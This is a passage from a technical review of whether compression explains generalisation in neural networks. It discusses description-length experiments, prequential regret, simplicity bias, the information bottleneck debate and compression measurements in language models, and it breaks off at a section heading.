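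The method of prediction matters too. In 2024, Grégoire Delétang and others built a predictor that weights each possible next symbol by how much it adds to the compressed length of the text so far. This works with any compressor, but it can introduce an error at every symbol. Suppose 0 has a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4. Compressed lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio of the two weights must be a power of two, and the closest available forecast is 2/3 and 1/3. Encoding with that forecast takes an extra 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols.

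### What a time limit changes in the case for compression

Data can have a short description and still not be learnable in practice. Suppose a pseudorandom function, which turns any input and a secret key into a random-looking bit, labels the 10,000 emails in the earlier example. A 1,000-bit program that contains the key fits every label, and the Occam bound correctly limits its error to 7%. But no fast learner can predict the labels of new emails noticeably better than chance, because doing so would distinguish the function's labels from random ones. The bound applies to any short rule a learner finds, but it does not guarantee that a learner can find one.

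The same example weakens any explanation of learning that appeals only to the low Kolmogorov complexity of real data, since pseudorandom labels also have low complexity. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues provide better support because their short descriptions came from trained networks, which are practical learners.

The older guarantees still apply to new data from the same source. Qiu and colleagues put the length of their requential code into such a bound and obtained guarantees that improved as language models grew. These guarantees cover the student that the code describes, not the original teacher. The theorem about order-preserving compressors adds no such guarantee, because it assumes a compressor that already works well on the whole source and does not show how a learner could obtain one from a limited sample.

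No theorem yet connects epiplexity with success on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee such success, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to the task. For a given dataset, a model with a shorter description is still better, but when choosing between datasets, they suggest preferring the one whose best model has a longer description.

The evidence that some sources have a lot of learnable structure is mostly empirical. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to log n, which is only about 30 when n is a billion bits. Their estimates for natural data grow much faster, as a power of the dataset's size. The proofs also count every polynomial-time algorithm as fast, even one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps. A real learner has a fixed amount of computing time and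 may miss patterns that are much easier to find than a seed.

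## Experiments on the description length of trained networks

Neural networks are practical learners with limited computing time, and researchers can measure how much they compress instead of proving what an ideal learner would do. Much of this work responds to a puzzle that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues raised in 2017. They trained standard image-recognition networks on images with random labels, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, because random labels are unrelated to the images. Yet the same kind of network predicts the labels of new images well when it is trained on correct labels.

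Neither the number of parameters nor the range of functions the network can represent can explain this difference, because both are the same in the two cases. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, it is still unclear whether the usual explanations of why learners avoid overfitting apply to practical networks. The compression view suggests that training on correct labels finds a network with a short description, whereas memorising random labels requires a long one. Testing this requires a way to measure the description length of a network with millions of weights.

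### How far networks compress their labels

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagined a sender and a receiver who both have a set of images. Only the sender has the labels, and must send them in as few bits as possible. They used two standard collections with ten categories each: 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the code length for all the labels in thousands of bits, including the bits needed to send the network. The figures for the two-part codes are minimums because they count only the weights.

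| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, specially compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Two-part codes need many more bits than sending the labels without a model. The variational code uses the bits-back method from PAC-Bayes bounds. The prequential code is by far the shortest, at 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3 bits without a model. Networks with millions of parameters can therefore compress their labels well, and the apparent conflict with the minimum description length (MDL) principle came from inefficient ways of describing the weights.

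The variational result gives the compression view less support. Variational training directly minimises the total description length, yet its code was two to five times as long as the prequential one. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best variational code classified only 66.5% of test images correctly, while the one with the best prequential code reached 93.3%. Blier and Ollivier leave the reason open. Evidently, training a network to minimise one particular description length does not always produce the shortest description or the best predictions.

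They also use the standard counting argument to prove that no code can compress random labels much. With probability above 99.9%, no program saves more than 11 bits on the whole list, even if it can consult the images. A network that has memorised random labels must therefore contain almost as much information as the list of labels. The Occam bound gives no useful guarantee for a description that long, so it does not imply that a memorising network should generalise.

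For correct labels, the link between a short prequential code and good generalisation is partly a matter of definition. The network encodes each block of labels before training on them, so the code is short only if the network predicts unseen labels well at most stages. Blier and Ollivier say that the code's efficiency comes directly from generalisation. It would therefore be circular to explain generalisation by the short code. A slow start also lengthens the code. One CIFAR-10 network predicted new labels better than a uniform guess after 1,000 images, but needed 5,000 before its total code was shorter than a plain list of the labels.

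### Prequential regret and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues tested whether the regret of a prequential code follows the generalisation gap. The regret is the code's length minus the finished network's total log loss on the same labels. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, that loss is small, so the regret is nearly the whole code length.

To measure the regret, they divided each training set into up to 40 blocks of increasing size, encoded the first block with equal probabilities for all categories, and trained the network further after each block.

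The CIFAR-10 experiment used 540 networks, 20 for each of 27 combinations of depth, batch size and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). The 20 networks in each combination were trained with different random seeds and different subsets of 15,000 images. The table shows how strongly the regret per image and several rival measures correlated with the generalisation gap. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

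| Measure | Correlation with gap in log loss | Correlation with gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Information in weights and internal layers combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Information that an internal layer keeps about the images | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Information that all the weights keep about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Regret did best in every comparison, although its lead was sometimes small. When Yang and colleagues compared rankings instead of values, regret's correlation with the gap in log loss was 0.88, and the best rival's was 0.85. They took the rivals' figures from an earlier paper by Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues, whose settings and image subsets they copied. As in that paper, they included only networks with a training accuracy above 85%.

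They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and again found correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any description length. These three were trained with very strong weight decay and learned fewer than a quarter of their training labels. Yang and colleagues limit their theory to networks that fit nearly all their training data, which excludes such networks.

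None of these experiments changed the regret while holding everything else fixed. Weight decay, for example, might reduce both the regret and the gap without one causing the other. The 540 networks also cover only 27 settings of one type of network trained on one collection of images, so they are much weaker evidence than 540 independent cases.

### A bound that excludes nothing

The correlation would carry more weight if a theorem derived good generalisation from low regret. Yang and colleagues try to prove such a theorem in two steps. They first show that, when training is deterministic, the expected regret is at least the average number of bits an ideal code needs to send the trained weights to a receiver who has the images but not the labels.

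This step requires the finished network to give the actual training labels at least as much probability as a hypothetical observer would. The observer knows the images, the final weights and how likely every possible set of labels was, and tries to infer which labels the network trained on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails under underfitting or strong memorisation, and that nobody can check it directly for realistic networks. The condition is also very hard to meet. If each image has only one possible label, the observer is certain of the labels, so a network with any remaining training loss fails the condition.

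The second step turns the description length into a limit on test errors. It assumes that a pool of labelled examples is split at random into training and test sets. The proof describes a network by stating first the split and then the weights. If the two sets are equally large, stating the split takes about 1.39 nats, or two bits, per training example, which is enough on its own to make the bound vacuous.

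Four examples can be split into two for training and two for testing in six ways. If a network labels exactly two of the four correctly, there is a 1/6 probability that those two form the training set, in which case the network has a perfect training score and gets every test label wrong. The proof can exclude this outcome only if 1/6 is smaller than the share of the permitted failure probability δ that it assigns to the network's description. That share is at most δ/12, because the proof divides half of δ among the six splits. Since δ/12 is always less than 1/6, the proof cannot exclude the outcome.

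The same argument works for training and test sets of any size. The probability of the worst split is 1 divided by the number of splits, and the assigned share is always smaller than that, so the bound allows a network with no training errors and zero regret to get every test label wrong. A second version of the bound, for training with randomness, has the same problem. When the training and test sets are the same size, the term for the split allows a divergence of 1.39 nats per training example, but the worst possible outcome has a divergence of only 0.69. Neither version adds support to the correlation.

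### Regret already contains the gap

Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a similar quantity that subtracts the finished network's average loss on test data instead of training data. They call it excess description length (EDL). For m training examples, the two definitions imply that

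regret = EDL + m × (test loss − training loss).

The expression in brackets is the generalisation gap in log loss, so the regret per example is the gap plus the EDL per example. Regret will tend to rise with the gap unless EDL falls enough to offset it. The table gives two invented cases with ten categories, in bits per example.

| | Prequential code | Training loss | Test loss | Regret | EDL | Gap |
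|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, mostly learned | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Random labels, memorised | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

Finzi and colleagues point out that the losses in a prequential code are effectively estimates of test loss, because the model encodes data before training on it. For networks with almost no training loss, the finding by Yang and colleagues therefore nearly amounts to this: networks that predict new images badly in the earlier stages also do so at the end. That can be useful to know, but holding back some of the training images would measure the gap more directly. The correlation with error rates does not follow from the equation, but it is unsurprising, since networks with a high log loss on new images usually make more mistakes on them.

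Without a useful bound, the correlation is modest evidence for the compression view. In these image networks, a quantity resembling a description length correlates with the generalisation gap, but much of that quantity measures performance on unseen data.

EDL separates the information a network has stored from the information that helps it with new data. The network in the second row of the table has stored 3.3 bits per label that are useless for other images, so regret counts them but EDL does not. Donoway and colleagues give an expected EDL of zero for random labels, assuming that the test loss stays at the level of a uniform guess. A network that gives confident wrong answers has a higher test loss, which can make EDL negative. They interpret a negative expected value as a sign that training has made the model generalise worse.

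They developed EDL to study whether further training teaches a language model a new ability or brings out one it already had. Their paper uses simple mathematical models instead of trained networks. In one, a rule saves one bit on 1% of inputs, so learning it improves the average prediction by only 0.01 bits. In another, a learner has to see an example of every concept before it can generalise. With 100 equally common concepts, this takes about 519 examples on average, and EDL rises fastest as the learner approaches full coverage. EDL can describe how learning proceeds, but it cannot be used to predict test loss, because calculating EDL requires measuring test loss first.

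### Weakening the bias towards simple functions

Testing whether simplicity helps cause generalisation requires changing how strongly a learner prefers simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function can be written as a list of 128 output bits, one for each possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They estimated a function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which, like gzip, looks for repeated patterns in the list.

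They first measured which functions a network favours before it sees any data. They set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. In networks whose units use the S-shaped tanh function, they could weaken the bias towards simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They estimated that even with the weakest bias they tested, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

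They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with the weaker bias generalised much worse. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network generalised badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

A weaker bias does so much harm because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves at the same rate, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If each extra bit instead multiplies a function's probability by 0.7, the total grows by a factor of 1.4 per bit, and functions that are 20 bits more complex are together more than 800 times as likely. Any given simple function is still more likely than any given complex one,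 but the network will usually end up with a complex one.

Changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, so a weaker bias might not be the only reason for the worse results. To check this, Mingard and colleagues combined the probabilities from random weights with an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity were to fit the training data. This calculation used no information about the training algorithm, yet it closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found. The bias was therefore already present in how weights map to functions, at least for these small networks.

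In another experiment, the researchers limited complexity by discarding every function above a chosen level. The random learner made the fewest errors when the limit matched the complexity of the target, and its errors grew steadily as the limit rose. Raising the limit made little difference to the strongly biased network because it rarely chose complex functions anyway. The intervention is particularly clean for the random learner, since it changes only which functions are available. However, the Occam bound implies that any equally small set of functions would have worked as well, provided it contained the target. Restricting the learner to simple functions worked here because the researchers had chosen a simple target.

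They found the same pattern in networks trained on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, where wider initial weights and more layers led to worse generalisation. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, the more strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is less direct.

Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports an intervention to strengthen it, using a simplified network whose weights take only discrete values. Each network corresponds to a logical formula made of "and" conditions joined by "or", and the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weights. Weight decay therefore favours short formulas, and it significantly improved generalisation.

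A stronger bias is not always better, though. Mingard finds that networks with random weights tend to follow Zipf's law, under which the second most probable function is half as probable as the first, the third is a third as probable, and so on. If the probabilities fall more slowly than this, some generalisation error is unavoidable. If they fall faster, the learner underfits many possible targets.

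### Why random weights favour simple functions

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that such a bias can arise even when every setting of the weights is equally likely. They analyse a learner that repeatedly draws random weights until its network classifies every training example correctly. They assume that some narrow network, the "teacher", gives the correct label for every input, and the learner's network, the "student", is wider.

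A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one if it contains a copy of the narrow network and the outgoing weights of its other neurons are all zero. The incoming weights of those neurons can then take any values, so functions that need few neurons correspond to a great many settings of the weights.

For example, suppose the student has 100 inputs, a middle layer of 1,000 neurons and one output, and each weight can take 16 values, including zero. Its 101,000 weights take 404,000 bits to list. The teacher has only five neurons in its middle layer. The student matches the teacher if five of its neurons have the right values for their 500 incoming and five outgoing weights, and the other 995 outgoing weights are zero. These 1,500 weights take 6,000 bits to list, so a random student matches the teacher with a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰.

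The learner will therefore need at most about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ attempts on average, and the proof can treat it as choosing from roughly that many networks. The number of training examples that guarantees an error below ε with confidence 1 − δ is

N = (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

where p is the probability that a random student matches the teacher. With p = 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. An Occam bound that counted all 404,000 bits of the student would require about 2.8 million.

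In deeper networks, the width of the student matters more, because shutting off a neuron means setting many weights to zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the requirement falls sharply if each neuron has its own adjustable scale, as it does under several common training techniques. Setting that scale to zero is then enough to shut off the neuron.

This theorem requires only that a narrow teacher exist, which is an assumption about the data, whereas the compression bounds for language models require someone to compress the trained network. ResNet50, a standard image network, has about 25% error on the large ImageNet collection. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound would account for this error if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters existed, but they cannot confirm that one does.

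Real networks also learn by gradual adjustment rather than random guessing, which is impractically slow beyond a few dozen examples. In small experiments in 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that the bias in the proof accounts for much of the generalisation in small networks, but the experiments don't show how much it contributes in large ones.

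### When the simplest feature is unreliable

The guarantees for these learners assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. If the source changes, a preference for simplicity can be harmful. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) studied this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained three clues. The shape of the digit determined the answer. Its colour was easy to use, but its relationship to the answer varied between environments. A small watermark could be highly predictive, but only for a network that had learned many separate patterns.

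Under MDL, the best clue depends on the amount of data. Suppose a model that uses colour takes 100 bits to describe and then needs 0.6 bits to encode each label, while one that uses shape takes 1,000 bits and then needs 0.2 bits per label. Colour gives the shorter total description until there are 2,250 examples, after which shape does.

To predict such switching points for real networks, Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each clue from the regret of a prequential code, using training data in which only that clue was informative. They then trained new networks on the complete images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each clue separately in the test images. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when the researchers made it less reliable, and started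 relying on watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. The observed switches were gradual, although the theory predicts abrupt ones.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished networks, because the researchers controlled how complex and predictive the clues were and made the predictions from separate training runs. But "description length" here measures how quickly the same kind of network learns a clue on its own. One could describe much of the result without mentioning compression by saying that networks start to use a harder clue once it predicts better and they have enough data to learn it.

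These switches occur as the dataset grows. In grokking, a network instead trains on a fixed dataset, memorises it, and starts to generalise only much later. A single value of prequential regret cannot track complexity through such a run, because it combines results from training on successively larger datasets. Training each network until it generalises would shorten the prequential code, but only because the network would predict unseen labels better. To test whether simplification causes the network to generalise, researchers would have to measure the description length of the weights throughout training and also change it directly.

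In the experiments by Marty and colleagues, the preference for short descriptions could help or hurt networks in new environments. With little data, it made them rely on colour, which failed when the relationship between colour and label changed. In the version with watermarks, it initially kept them from relying on the watermarks, which took too many bits to learn. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the watermarks became worth learning. Beyond that point, more data helped the networks compress labels from the training environments but made their predictions less reliable in new ones.

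## Experiments on what networks keep and discard about their inputs

In the experiments by Marty and colleagues, a network could rely on a digit's shape and ignore its colour. The description length of its weights does not show whether it did, so researchers have to measure how much information about a particular image remains in the network's internal activity. One measure can be low when the other is high. A layer that copies its input takes few bits to describe and discards nothing, while a layer that outputs "yes" for an arbitrary list of a million images and "no" for all others takes many bits to describe but reduces every image to one bit.

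A layer's representation of an input is its activity in response to that input. Compressing a representation is lossy, and some researchers think networks generalise because they discard details that do not matter for the task. In *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin (2026) gives the biological example of a giant clam, whose visual system reduces the world to movement and no movement. This is enough for the clam to slam shut when a predator swims by.

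### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits that knowing one of them saves in describing the other. For an input X and its representation Z,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X) is the entropy of the input and H(X|Z) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows Z.

Suppose a clam faces one of eight equally likely scenes. Something either moves or does not, and the water is one of four colours. The clam should close its shell exactly when something moves. It takes three bits to describe the scene and one bit to describe the correct action, Y.

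| What the representation keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) − 2 I(Y;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and colour | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Movement only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Colour only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is an example of the information bottleneck objective, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. The best encoder, or map from inputs to representations, minimises I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z). Here β is the weight of each relevant bit relative to each bit about the input. With β = 2, the best representation keeps only movement. If β is below 1, keeping a relevant bit adds more to the objective than it subtracts, so the best representation keeps nothing.

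Merging the four colours also makes learning easier, because the clam has two cases to learn instead of eight and four times as many examples of each. But no later layer can recover the colour, so merging them would become a handicap if a new task depended on colour. Every kind of abstraction carries this risk of discarding information that a later task needs.

### The claim of a compression phase

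In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that deep networks learn by optimising this trade-off. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on networks small enough to analyse completely. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 bits, and each label was yes or no. The networks had up to seven hidden layers of tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, the researchers sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

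Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, successive batches of examples pushed the weights in much the same direction, the error fell quickly, and the layers gained information about the labels. In a much longer compression phase, random differences between batches dominated the updates, and the layers lost information about the inputs as the weights drifted among settings that all had a low training error. They argued that this drift removes irrelevant detail, and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

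Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim in 2018. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts that they repeated the experiment with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they found no compression phase with ReLU, which is far more common in practice than tanh. The networks without compression performed about as well as the others. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of the field, reports that they also showed that deep linear networks can generalise without compression. The argument became heated, and a reply on the public review site OpenReview stated that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

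The activation function matters because of the bins. Suppose the weighted inputs to a tanh neuron add up to 0.5 for one pattern and 0.75 for another. The neuron's outputs are 0.46 and 0.64, which lie in different bins. If training makes the weights four times as large, the sums become 2 and 3 and the outputs become 0.96 and 0.995. Both outputs are now in the top bin, which starts at 0.93, so the two patterns count as one in the estimate. A ReLU neuron's outputs would move further apart, from 0.5 and 0.75 to 2 and 3.

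### What a falling estimate measures

The exact mutual information in these networks hardly depends on training, so better estimates could not have settled the dispute. A network without randomness always gives the same response to the same input. If no two of the 4,096 patterns produce the same activity in a layer, the activity identifies the pattern, and the mutual information is 12 bits before and after training. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) cites a general proof by Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues that in a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh, mutual information with the input is constant if the inputs are discrete and infinite if they are continuous. The information that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw disappear was therefore lost in the binning. ReLU, by contrast, can destroy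 information, because it turns every negative number into zero.

Researchers get a more informative estimate by adding noise or using bins, either of which hides small differences. The estimate then falls when the representations of different inputs move closer together. *To Compress or Not to Compress* describes a 2021 finding that this fall is essentially equivalent to the clustering, or geometrical compression. The clustering could still help a network, since later layers may be unable to use tiny differences reliably. But how much compression researchers find depends on the bin width or noise level they choose.

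Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adapt to the network's activity and found compression even with activation functions that, unlike tanh, do not level off. The amount of compression varied with the activation function and the random starting weights, and weight decay increased it. Only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalisation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* lists two later findings of compression, one in ReLU networks whose task contained irrelevant information and one in VGG16, a larger image network. Saxe and colleagues were therefore right that the compression phase is not universal, but it also occurs in networks that do not use tanh.

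### An encoder that memorises and looks compressed

Even a perfect estimate would leave open whether compression helps. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and others conjectured that, with confidence 1 − δ and n training examples,

generalisation gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

If this were true, removing one bit from a representation would be worth about as much as doubling the amount of data.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show why the conjectured formula fails. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and a learner has 10,000 labelled messages. Its encoder stores these messages, outputs the correct label for each, and outputs "ordinary" for any other message. The representation never contains more than one bit. On the training messages, it keeps everything about the label and nothing else, so it is an ideal solution to the bottleneck problem. With 95% confidence, the formula limits the generalisation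 gap to 1.7 percentage points. The actual gap is about 50 points, because the encoder makes no mistakes on the training messages but labels all new spam "ordinary".

The formula holds only if the encoder, like the code in the Occam bound, is fixed before the training data are drawn. In this example the encoder did all the memorising, and I(X;Z) does not measure the information stored in the encoder.

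Even when the encoder is fixed, low entropy does not guarantee that a learner needs few examples, because entropy is an average. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that reaching an error of 1% can take as many as 2¹⁰⁰ examples for some sources with two bits of entropy. Such a source usually produces the same few inputs but has an enormous number of rare ones, each of which may have its own label.

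### Adding the cost of the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a bound that counts what the encoder has learned. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the generalisation gap is at most about

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n).

I(X;Z|Y) is the information that the representation Z keeps about the input X beyond what the label Y reveals. For the clam, this is two bits if the representation keeps both movement and colour, and zero if it keeps only movement. I(φ;S) is the information that the encoder φ contains about the training set S. For the spam filter that memorises, this is at least one bit per training message, so the bound rightly gives no useful guarantee.

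I(φ;S) is zero if the encoder was trained on other data, as when engineers freeze the early layers of a network trained on a large public dataset and train only the last layers on their own data. A compressed representation then guarantees a small gap. When the encoder learns from the same data, the guarantee also depends on how much information about that data its weights store, so the argument for compressed representations again relies on limiting the information in the weights.

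The bound also makes the choice of bins less arbitrary. Wider bins lower the estimate of mutual information but change the network's predictions, so Kawaguchi and colleagues add a penalty for the largest resulting change in loss. They stress that limiting the information in a representation is one way to control the generalisation gap but "not the only or necessary way".

They tested the theory on the 540 CIFAR-10 networks whose settings Yang and colleagues later copied to measure prequential regret. The combined measure did better than either of its parts, but the result for representations alone depended heavily on how they summarised the layers. Taking the lowest value of I(X;Z) in any layer gave a correlation of 0.72 with the gap in log loss, the figure Yang and colleagues used for comparison. Taking the average gave only 0.21. When they compared rankings instead of values, the average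 did better, with 0.85 against 0.71 for the lowest value.

In another experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks while holding an estimate of I(X;Z) at about half its usual level. The generalisation gap still varied between networks. So did a second estimate of I(X;Z), which means that holding the first estimate fixed did not necessarily hold compression fixed. The second estimate had a correlation of 0.37 with the gap, and adding the information in the weights raised this only to 0.39.

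### Language models as lossy compressors

These experiments used small networks or image classifiers. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) extended them to language models. They used 10,000 samples of web text to study copies saved during the training of OLMo2, a family of open models with one, seven and 32 billion parameters.

The estimator used by Conklin and colleagues depends only on the direction of each internal vector, not its length. They compare each vector with 100 random directions and divide one unit of weight among those directions, giving more to closer ones. Averaging these weights over all the text gives a distribution whose entropy measures how widely the vectors are spread. They then repeat the calculation for each token separately. If the vectors for each token cluster together while the vectors as a whole are spread out, the representation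 contains a lot of information about the token. The final figure is an average over all layers.

As Tishby predicted, the seven-billion-parameter model first gained information about the next token and then, as its loss levelled off, slowly lost information about the current one. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The smallest model completed the first phase but then oscillated without compressing much. When Conklin and colleagues measured information about three or four tokens of context instead of one, the compression phase reduced information about both past and future text. They suggest this happens because the two are so alike in language that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

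They also compared 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

| What the representation contains | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Information about the next token per bit about the current token | 0.52 |
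| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Conklin and colleagues call the ratio in the third row "optimality" and treat 1 as its upper limit. The limit is not strict, because the representation can carry information about the next token from earlier words as well as from the current token. The ratio is still useful for comparison. A high ratio does not require much information, since a representation with only a hundredth of a bit about each token would score 1.

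The correlation of 0.52 is noteworthy because the measurements came from general web text, not from the benchmarks. However, the models also differ in age, training data and training methods, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences from that of compression. The kind of information a model keeps seems to matter at least as much as how much it discards. The strongest predictor in the table measures whether the model keeps one particular kind of information, not how much it compresses. For following instructions, the ratio had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.39 for information about preferences.

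### The same models under another measure

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied some of the same models using effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a model's internal vectors vary. If the vectors vary equally in 100 directions, the effective rank is 100, and if nearly all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1.

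The vectors went through three phases. They collapsed onto a few directions early in training, then spread out over two to three times as many, then concentrated again. A model's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of short phrases in its training data near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the later compression, whereas accuracy on the science questions of SciQ rose during both the expansion and the compression.

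The two studies agree about the seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 model but differ on others. Conklin and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters was still expanding late in training, and attributed this to too little training data. They also found that small models generally struggle to compress. Li and colleagues found a compression phase across the Pythia family, and even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Whether a model counts as compressing depends partly on the measure. Li and colleagues used effective rank, which is not an estimate of mutual information. Shrinking 99 of 100 directions to a thousandth of their size would reduce the effective rank to almost 1 without giving any two inputs the same representation. They also measured only the last token of each text, and mainly the last layer.

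Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a very simple model that learned to classify inputs. All three appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The phases can therefore arise from ordinary training on uneven data, without any separate tendency to discard irrelevant information.

### Making a model compress

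Unlike these two studies, Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, changed how much a model compressed. The model was a small 12-layer GPT trained on 730 million tokens of web text. Yu measured compression by matrix-based entropy, which, like effective rank, is low when a few directions account for most of the variation in the model's internal vectors.

During ordinary training, this entropy fell overall. Yu also checked at each step whether the weight change that would reduce the loss would reduce the entropy too. The answer alternated between yes and no, which Yu interprets as a cycle of memorisation and compression, comparable to waking and sleep. But the alternation was irregular, and two unrelated directions of change would also agree slightly at some steps and disagree slightly at others, so the alternation alone is weak evidence of a cycle.

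Yu's training method, Gated Phase Transition, creates such a cycle deliberately. It trains on the loss alone until progress stalls, then adds a penalty for entropy, and drops the penalty if the loss gets noticeably worse or the entropy stops falling. Applying the penalty constantly often made the representations collapse. With alternation, the loss on held-out text fell from 3.31 to 3.15, or 4.8%, while entropy in the eight penalised layers fell by 70.5% on average. This is the most direct evidence that compressing representations can help a language model. But Yu compared the method only with ordinary training, so another way of constraining the model might have worked equally well. The lower loss could also come from a better fit to the training text rather than a smaller generalisation gap.

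Yu also trained a model to multiply one- to three-digit numbers and tested it on four- to six-digit numbers. The new method reduced the loss on the longer numbers from 4.33 to 2.82. If these losses are in nats, as is usual for such models, even the improved model did worse than guessing each digit at random, which gives a loss of about 2.30. The model had become less confident in its wrong answers but had not learned to multiply longer numbers. Yu adds that results on this test were unstable across training runs.

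In a third experiment, a small network learned two conflicting tasks. Compared with mixed training, the method reduced the entropy of the network's representations by 80% on one task and 91% on the other, but the error on both stayed at 0.03. The representations of the two tasks also moved further apart, which might help in later learning.

Yu also offers a proof that lower entropy reduces the generalisation gap. The proof applies a result about fixed inputs to the network's learned representations, so it omits what learning the encoder adds to the gap, as the 2019 conjecture did.

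Compression of representations does not explain generalisation in all networks, because some generalise without it and an encoder that memorises can compress without generalising. Compression often accompanies better performance in language models, and Yu's result on web text makes it plausible that encouraging it can help. Researchers could test whether compression itself is responsible by comparing Yu's method with a penalty that constrains the model equally strongly but leaves entropy unchanged, and measuring the loss on both training and held-out text. They would also need to measure compression with several estimators, since a penalty can lower one measure without lowering another.

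## Measurements of language models as compressors

How much a representation seems to compress depends on the estimator. Lossless compression is easier to measure, because researchers can compare any two language models by their log loss on the same file. It is less obvious why a model that encodes ordinary text in fewer bits should also be better at answering questions or writing programs.

### Why compressing text might help with other tasks

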